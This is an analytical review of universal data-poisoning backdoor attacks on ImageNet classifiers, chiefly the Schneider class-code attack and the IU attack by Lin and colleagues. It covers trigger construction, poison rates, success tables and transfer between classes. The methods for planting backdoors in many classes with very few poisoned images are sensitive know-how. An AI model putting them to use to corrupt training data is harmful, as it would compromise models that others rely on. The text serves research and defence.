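The attacker makes the poisoned samples in rounds, going through every target class once per round. For each class, the attacker picks a random image from the clean dataset, adds the trigger for that class and changes the label to match. Unlike in BadNets, the altered image replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size. With p poisoned images and K classes, there are p/K rounds, rounded down. On ImageNet-1K, each class received between two and eight poisoned images. In tests on larger datasets, 12,000 poisoned images came to six per class with 2,000 classes and two per class with 6,000.

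The images come from the whole dataset, so the trigger for "school bus" might go on pictures of a goldfish and a teapot. On ImageNet-1K, about one in a thousand randomly chosen images already belongs to the target class.

### Why 30 bits are too few

Thirty bits look like far more than the attack needs. Ten bits can already distinguish 1,024 classes if someone assigns the codes by hand. If a computer assigned 30-bit codes by flipping a fair coin for every bit, two given classes would have the same code with probability 1/2³⁰. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 classes, so the expected number of clashes would be

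499,500 ÷ 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0005

Even with 6,000 classes, the expected number of clashes would be only about 0.017. Yet Schneider and colleagues write that 30 bits are too few to distinguish all the classes in ImageNet-1K, and that this is why the attack falls short of 100% success even with a lot of poisoned data.

The coin-flip calculation doesn't apply because the bits come from features. Similar classes tend to fall on the same side of the centre in many dimensions, so their bits are correlated. The method depends on this correlation, but the correlation also leads to clashes. For example, ImageNet-1K has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are hard to separate with a code based on how the images look.

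A formula from research on search engines gives a sense of the scale. Large image collections often store a short binary code for each item so that a program can find similar items quickly. The survey *Learning to Hash for Indexing Big Data* (2015) gives the chance that two items get the same bit when a random plane divides the space:

P(same bit) = 1 − θ/180°

where θ is the angle between the two items. In the attack, the corresponding angle is the one between two class averages as seen from the centre. At 90°, the chance is one half per bit, as with a coin, and a full match over 30 bits is practically impossible. At 30°, the chance of a full match is 0.4%, and at 10° it is 18%. The planes in the Schneider attack come from LDA and aren't random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how fast the risk grows for classes that lie close together. In a search engine, it is useful for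 similar items to end up with the same code. The attacker needs similar classes to have similar codes that still differ somewhere.

Bits that split the classes unevenly also make clashes more likely. ImageNet-1K has about 120 dog breeds. If one dimension mainly separates dogs from everything else, comparing with the centre gives a 1 to the 120 breeds and a 0 to the other 880 classes. Two classes picked at random then agree on that bit 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split, and the bit doesn't help distinguish one breed from another.

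In the toy example, the third bit is always the opposite of the first, so it adds no information. LDA directions don't duplicate each other like this, because the class averages are uncorrelated from one direction to the next. But this doesn't guarantee that any direction separates two particular breeds of dog.

Clashes put a ceiling on the attack. Two classes with the same code have the same trigger, and the model gives one answer for each triggered image, so the success rates of the two classes can't add up to more than 100%. It follows that

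average ASR ≤ number of different codes ÷ number of classes

The patch's best result on ImageNet-1K was 95.7%. If clashes were the only cause of failure, there would be about 957 different codes for the 1,000 classes. The real number could be higher, because the model can also confuse codes that are nearly equal. Two grids that differ in a single square differ in 64 pixels, or 0.13% of the image, and the model has to learn that this square alone decides between two classes. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many codes coincide, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

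Classes that look alike are the most likely to share a code, so a trigger meant for "sunglasses" may produce "sunglass". This counts as a complete failure in the ASR, but it may matter less than that to an attacker.

### What longer codes cost

More bits would separate more classes. Under the formula for random planes, going from 30 bits to 60 cuts the chance that two classes 10° apart clash from 18% to about 3%. Schneider and colleagues expect that a longer code would let the attack reach 100% but would also need more poisoned images.

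This drawback is unsurprising, because the model has to learn more squares from the same number of examples, and the extra squares are less useful. LDA ranks its directions by how well they separate the classes, so the 31st separates them less well than any of the first 30. Along these later directions, more class averages lie close to the centre, where the bits depend partly on chance. A bit shared by chance doesn't link classes that the model represents similarly.

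Longer codes also take up more space. Sixty squares of the same size would cover 7.7% of the image, twice as much as before, and would be easier to notice. The attacker could use smaller squares, but each would be a weaker signal. In the blend version, the trigger already fills the whole image, so doubling the number of bits halves the area of each rectangle.

Schneider and colleagues used 30 bits in every experiment, so they did not test the benefits or drawbacks of changing the code length. Lin and colleagues, who build their own triggers from 50-bit codes, varied the length and found that longer codes worked better.

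### The random-trigger baseline

To test whether the codes help, Schneider and colleagues compared their attack with two baselines that give each target class its own random pattern instead. They built a patch baseline from BadNets and a blend baseline from the blended attack of Chen and colleagues. The patch baseline uses a grid of 30 randomly coloured squares with the same position and dimensions as the attack's patch. The blend baseline spreads a random grid over the whole image at the same blend ratio as the attack, 0.2.

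In these baselines, the pattern for "tiger" is no more similar to the pattern for "cat" than to the one for "bus". Training on one trigger should therefore do little to help the model learn the others, and the comparison is meant to isolate the effect of this transfer between triggers.

The patch baseline differs from the attack in a second way, however, because its squares are coloured while the attack's are black or white. Each square in the attack has only two possible states, so each state appears in many triggers, even if the attacker assigns the codes at random. If the baseline's colours come from a wide range, two of its triggers will rarely share an identical square, and the model can reuse little of what it learns from one trigger to recognise another. That could make the baseline harder to learn from a few images, whether or not the attack's codes reflect real similarities between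 classes.

With plenty of poisoned data, the difference probably favours the baseline. Two classes almost never get the same random coloured grid, so the baseline avoids the limit that shared codes place on attack success. This is consistent with the patch baseline's perfect score at the highest poison rate.

A closer control would shuffle the attack's own 1,000 black-and-white grids among the classes. This would remove only the link between similar classes and similar triggers, while keeping the colours, the number of squares and even the duplicate codes the same. Without that test, we can't rule out that part of the attack's advantage over the baseline at low poison rates comes from using two colours.

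## Attack success and the number of poisoned images

Backdooring every class by poisoning data once looked impractical because it seemed to require poisoning about a tenth of the dataset. According to Schneider and colleagues, attacks that change labels need hundreds of poisoned images to reach one target class, and that many in every class would be more than 10% of the dataset. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, so 10% is about 128 per class, or 128,000 in total. Lin and colleagues make the same calculation with 120 images per class, or 9.4% of the dataset, and conclude that a victim would probably notice.

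The result depends on how many poisoned images a single class requires, and estimates of that number vary a lot. Schneider and colleagues also write that most attacks need over 0.1% of the dataset for one class. On ImageNet-1K that is 1,280 images, and using that many for each of the 1,000 classes would take the entire training set. But Chen and colleagues, one of the sources they cite for "hundreds", needed only about 50 images for a success rate above 90% in face recognition. Fifty per class would be 3.9% of ImageNet-1K.

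Whatever the starting figure, the calculation assumes that a thousand backdoors require a thousand times as many poisoned images as one. The random-trigger baseline tests this assumption because it gives each class its own unrelated pattern.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each poisoned version of the dataset, for up to 90 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. They also cropped images at random and flipped some of them left to right, a standard way to add variety to training data. The attacker adds the trigger before the cropping and flipping, so the grid is sometimes mirrored or partly cut off during training. With two poisoned images per class, each trigger appears at most 180 times in training.

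They also used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving or the model begins to overfit. A model overfits when it memorises its training images in ways that don't help with new ones.

The table shows the average attack success rate over all 1,000 classes.

| Poisoned images | Per class | Poison rate | Patch, class codes | Patch, random | Blend, class codes | Blend, random |
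|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

A model unaffected by the triggers would score 0.1%, so random patches had no effect at two images per class and very little at five. At eight, they worked every time and beat the class codes by more than four points. The class codes improved by only 0.2 points between five and eight images per class.

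The blend trigger needs more poisoned images than the patch trigger. With two images per class it was useless to an attacker, but with eight its success rate was within three percentage points of the patch's. Lin and colleagues list the same three success rates for the blend trigger and add a fourth, 94.3% with 11 images per class. The three rates match to a tenth of a point, so they probably come from the original paper rather than a new run.

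Random blend triggers failed at every poison rate. They must need more than eight images per class, but no experiment shows how many more.

### Late learning and early stopping

The success rate of the random patches rose so abruptly, from 2.1% to 100%, because the model learns them late. Schneider and colleagues tracked attack success during training and found that the model learned the random triggers only once it had begun to overfit, after about 70 epochs, whereas it learned the class-code triggers gradually throughout training.

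They don't explain the delay in detail, but a plausible reason is that early in training, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to fit patterns that many images share. A random grid that appears in five images out of 1.28 million makes almost no difference to the total loss. A goldfish image with a strange grid and the label "school bus" is much like a labelling mistake, and the model fits such exceptions last, when it already gets most other images right. The squares of a class code appear far more often. If a bit splits the classes evenly, each of its two values appears on half of the poisoned images, or about 1,000 images even at the lowest poison rate.

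When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, their models learned the backdoor first. When few images are poisoned, a backdoor can evidently be one of the last things a model learns.

Early stopping therefore works as an accidental defence against random triggers at low poison rates, because the model hasn't yet learned them if training ends at epoch 70. With more poison the model learns them earlier, and with eight images per class it had learned the whole backdoor before training stopped. A victim can't defend against class codes this way, because the model learns them gradually alongside everything else, and stopping early enough to avoid them would also greatly reduce clean accuracy.

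Every run used early stopping, so the 2.1% for random patches applies to a victim who stops early. A victim who trained for the full 90 epochs might well have had a working random-trigger backdoor at 5,000 poisoned images, and perhaps at fewer. Schneider and colleagues give no final success rates without early stopping, so the advantage of class codes against such a victim is unknown.

### Differences between classes

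The average of 80.1% is a poor guide to any single class. With 2,000 poisoned images, success ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 98%, which means that the weaker half of the classes averaged only about 63%. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median rose to 100% and the weaker half averaged about 91%, but at least one class was still at 0%.

(These figures go with averages of 81.0% and 95.4%, slightly different from the 80.1% and 95.5% in the main results. Schneider and colleagues don't say why.)

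If two classes share a code, as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" may, that could explain a success rate of zero, and more poisoned images would not help. Other causes are possible, and Schneider and colleagues say only that some classes are harder to target.

An attacker targeting one particular class would care more about this spread than about the average. The attacker can't see the victim's model, so they could only test a trigger in advance by training a similar model on the poisoned data. Random patches carry less of this risk because they either work for nearly every class or fail altogether.

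### Clean accuracy

More poison did not make the models worse at classifying ordinary images. With patch triggers and class codes, clean accuracy was 68.94%, 68.92% and 68.91% at the three poison rates, compared with 68.49% for the model trained on clean data. With blend triggers it was 68.51%, 68.77% and 69.78%.

The clean model may have scored low by chance. Lin and colleagues report 69.71% for a clean ResNet-18, 1.2 points higher, so two clean models can differ by about as much as the backdoored ones do.

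### Two thousand to six thousand classes

In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and increased the size of the dataset. They trained a ResNet-101 for up to 60 epochs on each of the sets with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes.

| Classes | Training images | Poisoned per class | Poison rate | Class codes | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
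| 2,000 | 3,024,392 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5,513,146 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7,804,447 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

Success with random triggers again changed abruptly. Six images per class gave almost complete control of 2,000 classes, but three per class had no effect on 4,000. A model without a backdoor would score 0.025% on 4,000 classes and 0.017% on 6,000, which round to the figures in the table. Success with the class codes fell more gradually and was still above 90% with three images per class.

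The number of classes and the number of poisoned images per class change together here, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the drop to 47.31%. Poisoning six images per class in the largest dataset (36,000 in total) would have helped to separate their effects.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling of about 96% on ImageNet-1K to their 30-bit codes. The result for 2,000 classes calls this explanation into question, because they used 30 bits there too and success reached 99.73% with twice as many classes. Average success can't exceed the number of different codes divided by the number of classes, so the 2,000 classes must have had at least 1,995 different codes.

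So 30 bits can be enough. The codes for the larger datasets came from CLIP, whose features may separate similar classes better than those of a ResNet-18. The 2,000 largest classes may also be easier to tell apart than those of ImageNet-1K, which include 120 dog breeds. Or duplicate codes may not have been the main problem on ImageNet-1K, and the smaller victim model may have had trouble distinguishing grids that differ in only a square or two. Counting the duplicate codes would settle much of this.

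### The claim about 6,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues write in their abstract that they controlled models with as many as 6,000 classes at a poison rate of 0.15%. Both numbers are correct, but the attack succeeded only 47.31% of the time in that setting. That is still nearly 3,000 times the rate expected by chance, and it would be a serious threat in some settings, for example if the attacker can keep trying with different pictures. But it isn't the degree of control that the ImageNet-1K results might suggest. The better evidence for the attack at low poison rates is its success rate of 80.1% on 1,000 classes at a poison rate of 0.16%, and 91.75% on 4,000 classes at 0.22%.

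Schneider and colleagues also expect that larger datasets will need a smaller share of poison, and mention LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. Their results don't show this trend. The smallest attack on ImageNet-1K had a success rate of 80.1% and the attack on 6,000 classes had one of 47.3%, though both used two poisoned images per class and nearly the same poison rate. The surrogate, the victim's architecture and the length of training also differed, so this comparison doesn't refute the prediction.

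### How much poison the class codes save

The opening calculation gave a requirement of 128 or more poisoned images per class, but the attack needed two. Most of that reduction does not come from class codes, because random patches gave full control of ImageNet-1K with eight images per class, 16 times fewer than calculated.

The class codes account for the rest of the reduction in poisoned images. Random patches failed with five images per class and succeeded with eight, so the smallest number that works is six, seven or eight. Class codes reached 80.1% attack success with two images per class, a three- to fourfold reduction. They reached 95.5% with five, a reduction of at most 1.6 times. An attacker who wants 100% on ImageNet-1K would do better with random patches, since the class codes never reached it.

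The larger datasets fit this pattern. Six poisoned images per class were enough for random triggers on 2,000 classes, and class codes reached 91.75% attack success on 4,000 classes with three per class. If six per class are also enough for random triggers on 4,000 classes, class codes roughly halve the number of poisoned images needed.

For patch triggers, class codes reduce the number of poisoned images needed by a measured factor of a few, when the number of poisoned images is smallest. That reduction can determine whether an attack works. An attacker who can alter 2,000 images but not 6,000 gets a success rate of 80.1% with class codes but fails with random patches, at least if the victim stops training early. For blend triggers the reduction could be much larger, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many images the random version needs.

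Schneider and colleagues also claim that targeting every class takes only slightly more poisoned images than targeting one. This is true if their figure of 0.1% for a single class is right, since 2,000 images is only 1.6 times 1,280. However, the random-patch result casts doubt on that figure, because it is unclear why one class should need hundreds of images when a thousand classes need only eight each.

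Earlier attackers may have used more poisoned images than they needed. Alternatively, the thousand random patches may make each other slightly more effective, because they all sit in the same corner and the model can learn from any of them that this corner matters. A single-target patch attack on ImageNet-1K with only eight poisoned images would help decide between these explanations, but Schneider and colleagues didn't run one.

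### Seeds and reruns

Schneider and colleagues report no random seeds, repeated runs or error bars, so each success rate appears to come from a single trained model. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment, which here include the model's starting weights, the order of the training images, the choice of images to poison and, in the baseline, the patterns themselves. Lin and colleagues give error margins for clean accuracy, but these cover triggers of different visibility, not repeated runs with different seeds.

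A different seed is very unlikely to close a gap of 80 points, but small differences, such as 95.5% against 95.7%, may well be noise. The 2.1% for random patches at 5,000 images is the result most likely to change with another seed. The model learns those patches around when training stops, so a slightly different run could have learned many more of them. The estimated saving in poisoned images from class codes would then be smaller.

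Two later papers tested the Schneider attack as a comparison for their own, which gives a partial check on its success rate. *FFCBA* (2025) reports success rates of 99.2% to 100% for it at a poison rate of 0.62%, on datasets with 10, 90 and 100 classes and with two victim architectures. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.5% to 100% on CIFAR-10, the German road signs and a 100-class version of ImageNet, in training runs without random cropping and similar changes to the images.

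The lowest of these figures, 94.5%, is for CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues argue that the attack is poorly suited to small images and small numbers of classes, because its patch is large and the code length is limited. The original patch of 30 squares has 1,920 pixels, more than the 1,024 in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

The two papers most likely describe the same trained models, so their results are probably not independent checks. For VGG-19, both papers report the same success rate and the same clean accuracy, to a hundredth of a percentage point, on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class ImageNet.

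Even so, the two papers report different losses of clean accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model, 5.7 points in *FFCBA* and 1.4 in Yin and colleagues' paper. The backdoored model scored 85.23% in both, but the clean models used for comparison scored about 90.9% and 86.6% respectively. Yin and colleagues got close to the higher figure when they trained a clean model with random changes to the images, so most of the 5.7 points probably comes from training the backdoored model without those changes rather than from the poison.

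The reruns confirm that the attack works outside the original team's experiments, but they provide little evidence of its advantage over random triggers. At a poisoning rate of 0.62%, each CIFAR-10 class gets about 31 poisoned images, and each class in the 100-class ImageNet gets about eight. Random patches also gave full control of ImageNet-1K at about eight images per class. Neither paper reports a run with two images per class.

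## Why poisoning some classes exposes the others

With 2,000 poisoned images, each class in ImageNet-1K gets only two examples of its trigger, yet the Schneider attack succeeds 80.1% of the time. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to inter-class poison transferability, the effect by which greater attack success on some classes raises attack success on other, separate classes. They define it for two sets of classes, A and B, with no class in common:

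(1/|A|) Σ ASR(a) ↑ ⟹ (1/|B|) Σ ASR(b) ↑

Here |A| is the number of classes in A, and the sum runs over all of them, so each side is an average success rate. The upward arrows mean "increases" and the double arrow means "implies".

The formula doesn't give the size of the effect. Taken literally, it also covers cases where nothing transfers, since adding poison to every class at once would raise both averages even if the classes had no influence on each other. A proper test has to keep the poison in B fixed and change only the poison in A.

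### One poisoned image per class

Schneider and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet-1K with the patch trigger. They put 100 classes in B and 900 in A, poisoned one image for each class in B, and spread the rest of the poison evenly over A. For example, the one poisoned image for "school bus" might be a photo of a teapot with the school bus trigger and label.

As they added poison to A, attack success on B rose from negligible to over 70%.

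A class's own poisoned images still matter, however. When each class in A had five poisoned images and each class in B had one, for a total of 4,600, success on B was 72.77%. In the main experiment, every class had five, for a total of 5,000, and average success was 95.5%. Since the totals are similar, most of the 23-point gap is probably due to each class in B having four fewer poisoned images.

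With the random-trigger baseline, more poison in A did not raise success on B. This comparison is informative only where the attack on A succeeded, because the definition concerns how success on B changes as success on A rises. In the main experiment, random patches reached 2.1% success with five poisoned images per class and 100% with eight. Eight images for each of the 900 classes in A, plus one for each class in B, make 7,300 poisoned images. At totals well below that, the baseline had little success on A that could have transferred to B.

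### Concentrating the poison in fewer classes

In a second test, Schneider and colleagues kept the total at 4,600 images and reduced the number of classes in A. Setting aside 100 images for B leaves 4,500 for A, which gives the following numbers of images per class.

| Classes in A | Poisoned images per class in A | Classes with no poison | Success on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 0 | 72.77% |
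| 600 | 7.5 | 300 | 70.45% |
| 300 | 15 | 600 | 71.78% |
| 100 | 45 | 800 | 67.72% |

The success rate on B fell by only five points while A shrank to a ninth of its size. Even that drop may be partly noise, because the rate rose slightly when A went from 600 classes to 300, and each figure is an average over 100 classes whose individual rates can differ greatly.

Much of the help probably comes from classes that look quite different from the one being helped, though Schneider and colleagues write that learning the trigger for one class has to reinforce the triggers of other, similar classes. Suppose a class in B has three close relatives among the other 999 classes. When A has 900 classes, it almost certainly includes at least one of them. When A has 100 classes chosen at random, the chance that it includes none is about 0.9³, or 73%. If transfer depended mainly on close relatives, most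 classes in B would have lost that help with the smaller A, and success should have dropped sharply.

### Learning squares instead of whole grids

Counting how often each part of a trigger appears in the training data suggests a likely mechanism, but nobody has looked inside one of these models to see how it recognises the triggers.

With 2,000 poisoned images, the complete grid for each class appears only twice, but if a bit splits the classes evenly, each of its values appears about 1,000 times. Even if a bit separates the 120 dog breeds from all other classes, its rarer value appears in 240 images. A model can therefore learn a detector for the colour of each square from hundreds of examples and then combine the detectors.

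The final layer is well suited to combining them. Suppose the features include one number for each square, +1 for black and −1 for white, and the weights for each class follow the same pattern as its code. The score for a class is then

score = 30 − 2 × (number of squares where the grid and the class code differ)

The intended class scores highest, at 30, but a class whose code differs in one square scores only slightly less, at 28. A class whose code differs in half of the squares scores 0.

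This would also explain how a single poisoned image could be enough for a class in B. With the usual loss, one training step on one image changes the weights of the labelled class by roughly

change in weights = learning rate × (1 − p) × features of the image

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to that label. If the features already contain a detector for each square, this step copies the entire code into the weights of the class at once. It also copies whatever the photo shows, such as the teapot, but more than a thousand clean teapot images with the correct label push back against that. If the model has no detectors for the squares yet, the same step stores very little about the grid. The poison in A builds the detectors, and the one image in B only has to link them to a label.

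The explanation also fits the second test. The 4,600 poisoned images contain each value of a balanced bit about 2,300 times, however many classes A has. The number of different grids in A falls from as many as 900 to at most 100. Even with 100 grids, each value of a balanced bit appears in about 50 of them, alongside many different combinations of the other squares.

Some variety of this kind is probably essential. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied when image models can recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a red square after seeing red circles and blue squares. They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on simple images, leaving out some combinations of two properties, and then tested the models on the missing combinations. The models did better when the training images covered more combinations,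 but not when there were simply more images of the same ones. They also proved that if a model represents each combination as the sum of a representation for each property, seeing each property value in two combinations is enough for it to generalise to all the rest.

These experiments had no backdoors, and they used two properties with many values each, while a grid has 30 squares with two values each. Recognising the trigger of a class in B is easier in one respect, because the model was trained on that exact grid once. But if variety matters in the same way, transfer should fail when A is very small. With only two classes in A, the model could distinguish their grids by any one square where they differ and ignore the other 29. Schneider and colleagues did not test fewer than 100 classes.

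### The trigger as a feature

Schneider and colleagues build on the view of Khaddaj and colleagues that poisoning adds a feature to the dataset. "Feature" here means any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or a red square in the corner, and not one of the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. Khaddaj and colleagues call the training images that have the property its support. They define its strength by how much one more example changes the model:

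strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the property, after training on exactly k such images. They measure the output by how strongly the model favours the image's label.

They tested this by adding a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelling those images as one target class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and grouped them by how many poisoned images were in that half. Models trained on more poisoned images favoured the target class more strongly when the square was present, but their output on clean images did not change.

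The strength can also fall to zero. In another attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, additional poisoned images made no difference to models trained on half of the data, but they did when Khaddaj and colleagues trained each model on only 30%. Presumably the larger samples contained more poison than the models needed to learn the backdoor.

In the transfer experiment, if school bus is in B, the property "has the complete grid for school bus" is supported by only one image, however much poison goes into A. The size of its support therefore can't explain why success rises to over 70%. The property "the first square is black" gains support with every batch of poison in A. About half of the classes may share this property, so it can't identify a class by itself, but 30 such properties together can. A universal backdoor built from class codes is therefore more like 30 weak features with wide support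 than 1,000 strong features with almost no support.

If a trigger is just another feature, a defender needs an assumption about the data or the attack to distinguish it from other features. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with the same amount of support. They tested this on backdoors with one target, and it is unclear whether it would hold for a single square of a class code.

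### Reuse or agreement

Schneider and colleagues give two reasons for the transfer. First, all the codes come from the same LDA directions, so each code contains information useful for learning the others. Second, the triggers correlate with features that the surrogate finds in real images. These explanations lead to different predictions.

The explanation above, in which the model learns to detect squares and reuses the detectors for every class, doesn't require the squares to mean anything. It would hold equally well if "tiger" and "teapot" swapped codes. If reuse is the full explanation, the surrogate and LDA are unnecessary, and an attacker could assign each class a random black-and-white grid.

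The triggers' agreement with real visual features could give the model a further shortcut. In the toy example of cat (2, 1, −1), tiger (2, −1, −1), lorry (−2, 1, 1) and bus (−2, −1, 1), the grid for "tiger" is black, white, white. If the attacker poisons many images for the other three classes and none for "tiger", the model can fit the three triggers with a simple rule. Each black square shifts the features up along its own dimension and each white square shifts them down, by 2 for the first square and by 1 for the others. Applied to the tiger grid, this rule gives a shift of (2, −1, −1), which is where tigers lie, so the model would output "tiger" without having seen that trigger.

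Real networks are much messier than this, but the example shows how codes that follow real features could help the attack. The model might learn which grid belongs to "tiger" without any poisoned examples for that class. With randomly assigned codes, it would need at least one, because the poison for other classes contains no information about the tiger grid.

The random-trigger baseline can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict its failure to transfer. Its coloured squares rarely repeat across classes, which removes reuse, and they are unrelated to what the classes look like, which removes agreement.

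The main experiment lacked a control that shuffles the black-and-white grids among the classes. The same control would separate the effects of reuse and agreement here. If success on B still reached about 70%, reuse alone would explain the result. If it stayed near zero, agreement would be essential, and a rate in between would suggest that both contribute. Schneider and colleagues report no such run, so their claim that correlating triggers with real features boosts transfer remains untested.

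Other attacks provide only indirect evidence. *FFCBA* argues that a trigger needs less poison if it correlates with the natural features of its target class, because training on clean images then also makes the model better at recognising the trigger. But FFCBA generates noise that a network already associates with the class, whereas no clean photo of a tiger contains a grid of black and white squares. Clean photos can teach the model where tigers lie in feature space, but not how to detect the squares.

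In the simplified model of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger that overlaps strongly enough with the real difference between two classes doesn't need any poison. With no poisoned data, the attack succeeds with probability

ASR = Φ(−S − Aρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the classes are, A is the size of the trigger, and ρ is its alignment with the class difference, from 1 (directly away from the target) to −1 (directly towards it). With S = 2 and A = 3, an unrelated trigger (ρ = 0) succeeds 2.3% of the time, one with ρ = −0.5 succeeds 30.9% of the time, and one with ρ = −1 succeeds 84.1% of the time. Seddik and Seddik don't count this as a backdoor, since the clean model already responds to the trigger. The grids in the Schneider attack are unlikely to work this way, because nothing in their design makes a clean model respond to them.

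Lin and colleagues found that their attack, IU, became much weaker when they removed the links between classes and when the dataset had only ten classes. But IU's triggers are noise patterns from a trained network, so these results don't show why black-and-white grids transfer.

### Protecting a few sensitive classes

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting even one class requires protecting the whole dataset. Their experiments clearly support part of this conclusion. An owner who worries only about "ambulance" can't ignore poison aimed at "teapot" or "goldfish", because it can make a single ambulance trigger in the training data much more effective.

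An owner who spot-checks a random tenth of the images labelled "ambulance" has a 90% chance of missing that one image. Inspecting all of them should work, at least if the wrong label is obvious, as it is when a goldfish is labelled "ambulance". For 100 sensitive classes, that means inspecting about 128,000 images.

However, the experiments don't cover a complete check, which would leave no poison in the sensitive classes. Every class in B had one poisoned image with its own trigger and label. The results therefore show that nearly complete protection of a class can fail, but they don't show that complete protection would fail.

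Transfer is most useful to an attacker who can change many images but very few with the sensitive label, perhaps because the owner guards that class more closely. For that attacker, a single poisoned image with that label could decide whether the attack works. An attacker who can poison any class has less need for transfer, because they can poison the sensitive classes directly.

The models from the second test could help settle this. When A had 100 classes, another 800 classes had no poison, and the runs with larger A had 300 and 600 such classes. Schneider and colleagues report success rates only for B. Testing the triggers of the unpoisoned classes on the same models would show whether an attacker can reach a class without poisoning any image for it. A success rate well above 0.1% would also be evidence for agreement with real features, because the model can't learn from reused squares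 alone which class an unseen grid belongs to.

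## Universal triggers that are hard to see

Anyone can see the grids and tints of the Schneider attack, which Schneider and colleagues list as a limitation. They expected a less detectable trigger to need more poisoned images to succeed as often, but they didn't measure how many more. IU, the attack by Lin and colleagues, uses faint noise spread over the whole picture. With two poisoned images per class on ImageNet-1K, it succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the visible patch.

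IU still starts from class codes, but a neural network turns them into patterns. The network is trained to make patterns that are faint and that fool an ordinary, unpoisoned classifier. The second aim makes the results harder to interpret, because a pattern that fools an unpoisoned model can work without a backdoor.

### From class codes to patterns

Lin and colleagues calculate a 50-bit code for each class by the Schneider method. They then build a graph, a set of points called nodes with links between some of them. Each class is a node, and two classes have a link if their codes differ in fewer than five bits. The link is weaker the more bits differ:

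weight = 0.1^(d/5)

where d is the number of differing bits. Identical codes give a weight of 1, one differing bit gives 0.63, and four give 0.16. If the bits were coin flips, two codes would differ in 25 bits on average, and almost no pair would be close enough for a link. The links therefore connect only classes that the surrogate represents very similarly.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that works on such a graph. Each node starts with a list of numbers, here its class code. In each layer, the network replaces each node's list with a weighted average of that list and its neighbours' lists. It then multiplies the result by a table of learned weights shared by all nodes and usually applies a simple nonlinear function.

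Suppose "cat" and "tiger" are each other's only neighbours and differ in one bit, which is 1 for cat and 0 for tiger. If each node's own value has a weight of 1 and its neighbour's has a weight of 0.63, averaging turns the 1 into 1 ÷ 1.63 = 0.61 and the 0 into 0.63 ÷ 1.63 = 0.39. The two classes are now more alike but still distinct. With a second layer, each class also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours.

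For each class, the network outputs a trigger made of 150,528 numbers, one for every colour value in a 224 by 224 image. The attacker adds these numbers to the pixels of a picture. Unlike Marksman, IU uses the same trigger for a given class on every picture.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the GCN to reduce two losses. The first limits visibility, which Lin and colleagues measure by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

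PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 255. PSNR is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a fainter pattern. At 30 dB the typical change is about 8 brightness levels, and every 6 dB halves it. The visibility loss is

max(0, p − PSNR)

where p is a threshold, normally 30 dB. Any pattern at least that faint has a visibility loss of zero.

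The second loss measures the attack. The program adds the trigger for a class to a clean image and runs the result through a public ResNet-18 that nobody has poisoned. It computes the ordinary classification loss with the attacker's class as the label, so the loss is low when this model already outputs that class. The model itself doesn't change during this training. The two losses combine as

total = 0.99 × visibility loss + 0.01 × attack loss

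A pattern that is 1 dB too visible adds 0.99 to the total loss, while one that gives the target class a probability of only 0.1% has an attack loss of 6.9 but adds just 0.07. The visibility threshold therefore acts almost as a hard limit, and training optimizes for the most effective patterns within it.

The attacker then adds the patterns to training images and changes the labels. The patterns are faint, but someone inspecting the data could still notice the wrong labels. *FFCBA* also uses PSNR in its training but leaves the labels correct.

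### Success rates on ImageNet-1K

Lin and colleagues compare IU with the Schneider blend trigger but leave out the patch trigger, which the table includes.

| Poison rate | Poisoned per class | IU | Schneider blend | Schneider patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 0.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 74.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.4% | 94.3% | Not tested |

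IU's large advantage over the blend trigger at a 0.16% poisoning rate almost disappears at 0.62%. Lin and colleagues argue that with more poison the model can learn each trigger directly, so links between classes matter less. The patch did better than IU at all three rates where both have results, but IU came fairly close with a much less conspicuous trigger.

The abstract gives a more flattering picture. Lin and colleagues write that IU achieves high success, "up to 91.3%", at poison rates "as low as 0.16%". These figures come from different poison rates, though they are easy to read as a pair. Success was 72.0% at 0.16%, and the 91.3% comes from runs at 0.62%, with four times as many poisoned images.

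Other experiments at 0.62% with apparently the same settings gave 91.3% and 92.7%, compared with 93.8% in the main results. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it is ordinary variation between runs, IU's 0.9-point lead over the blend trigger at that rate is weak evidence that IU is better.

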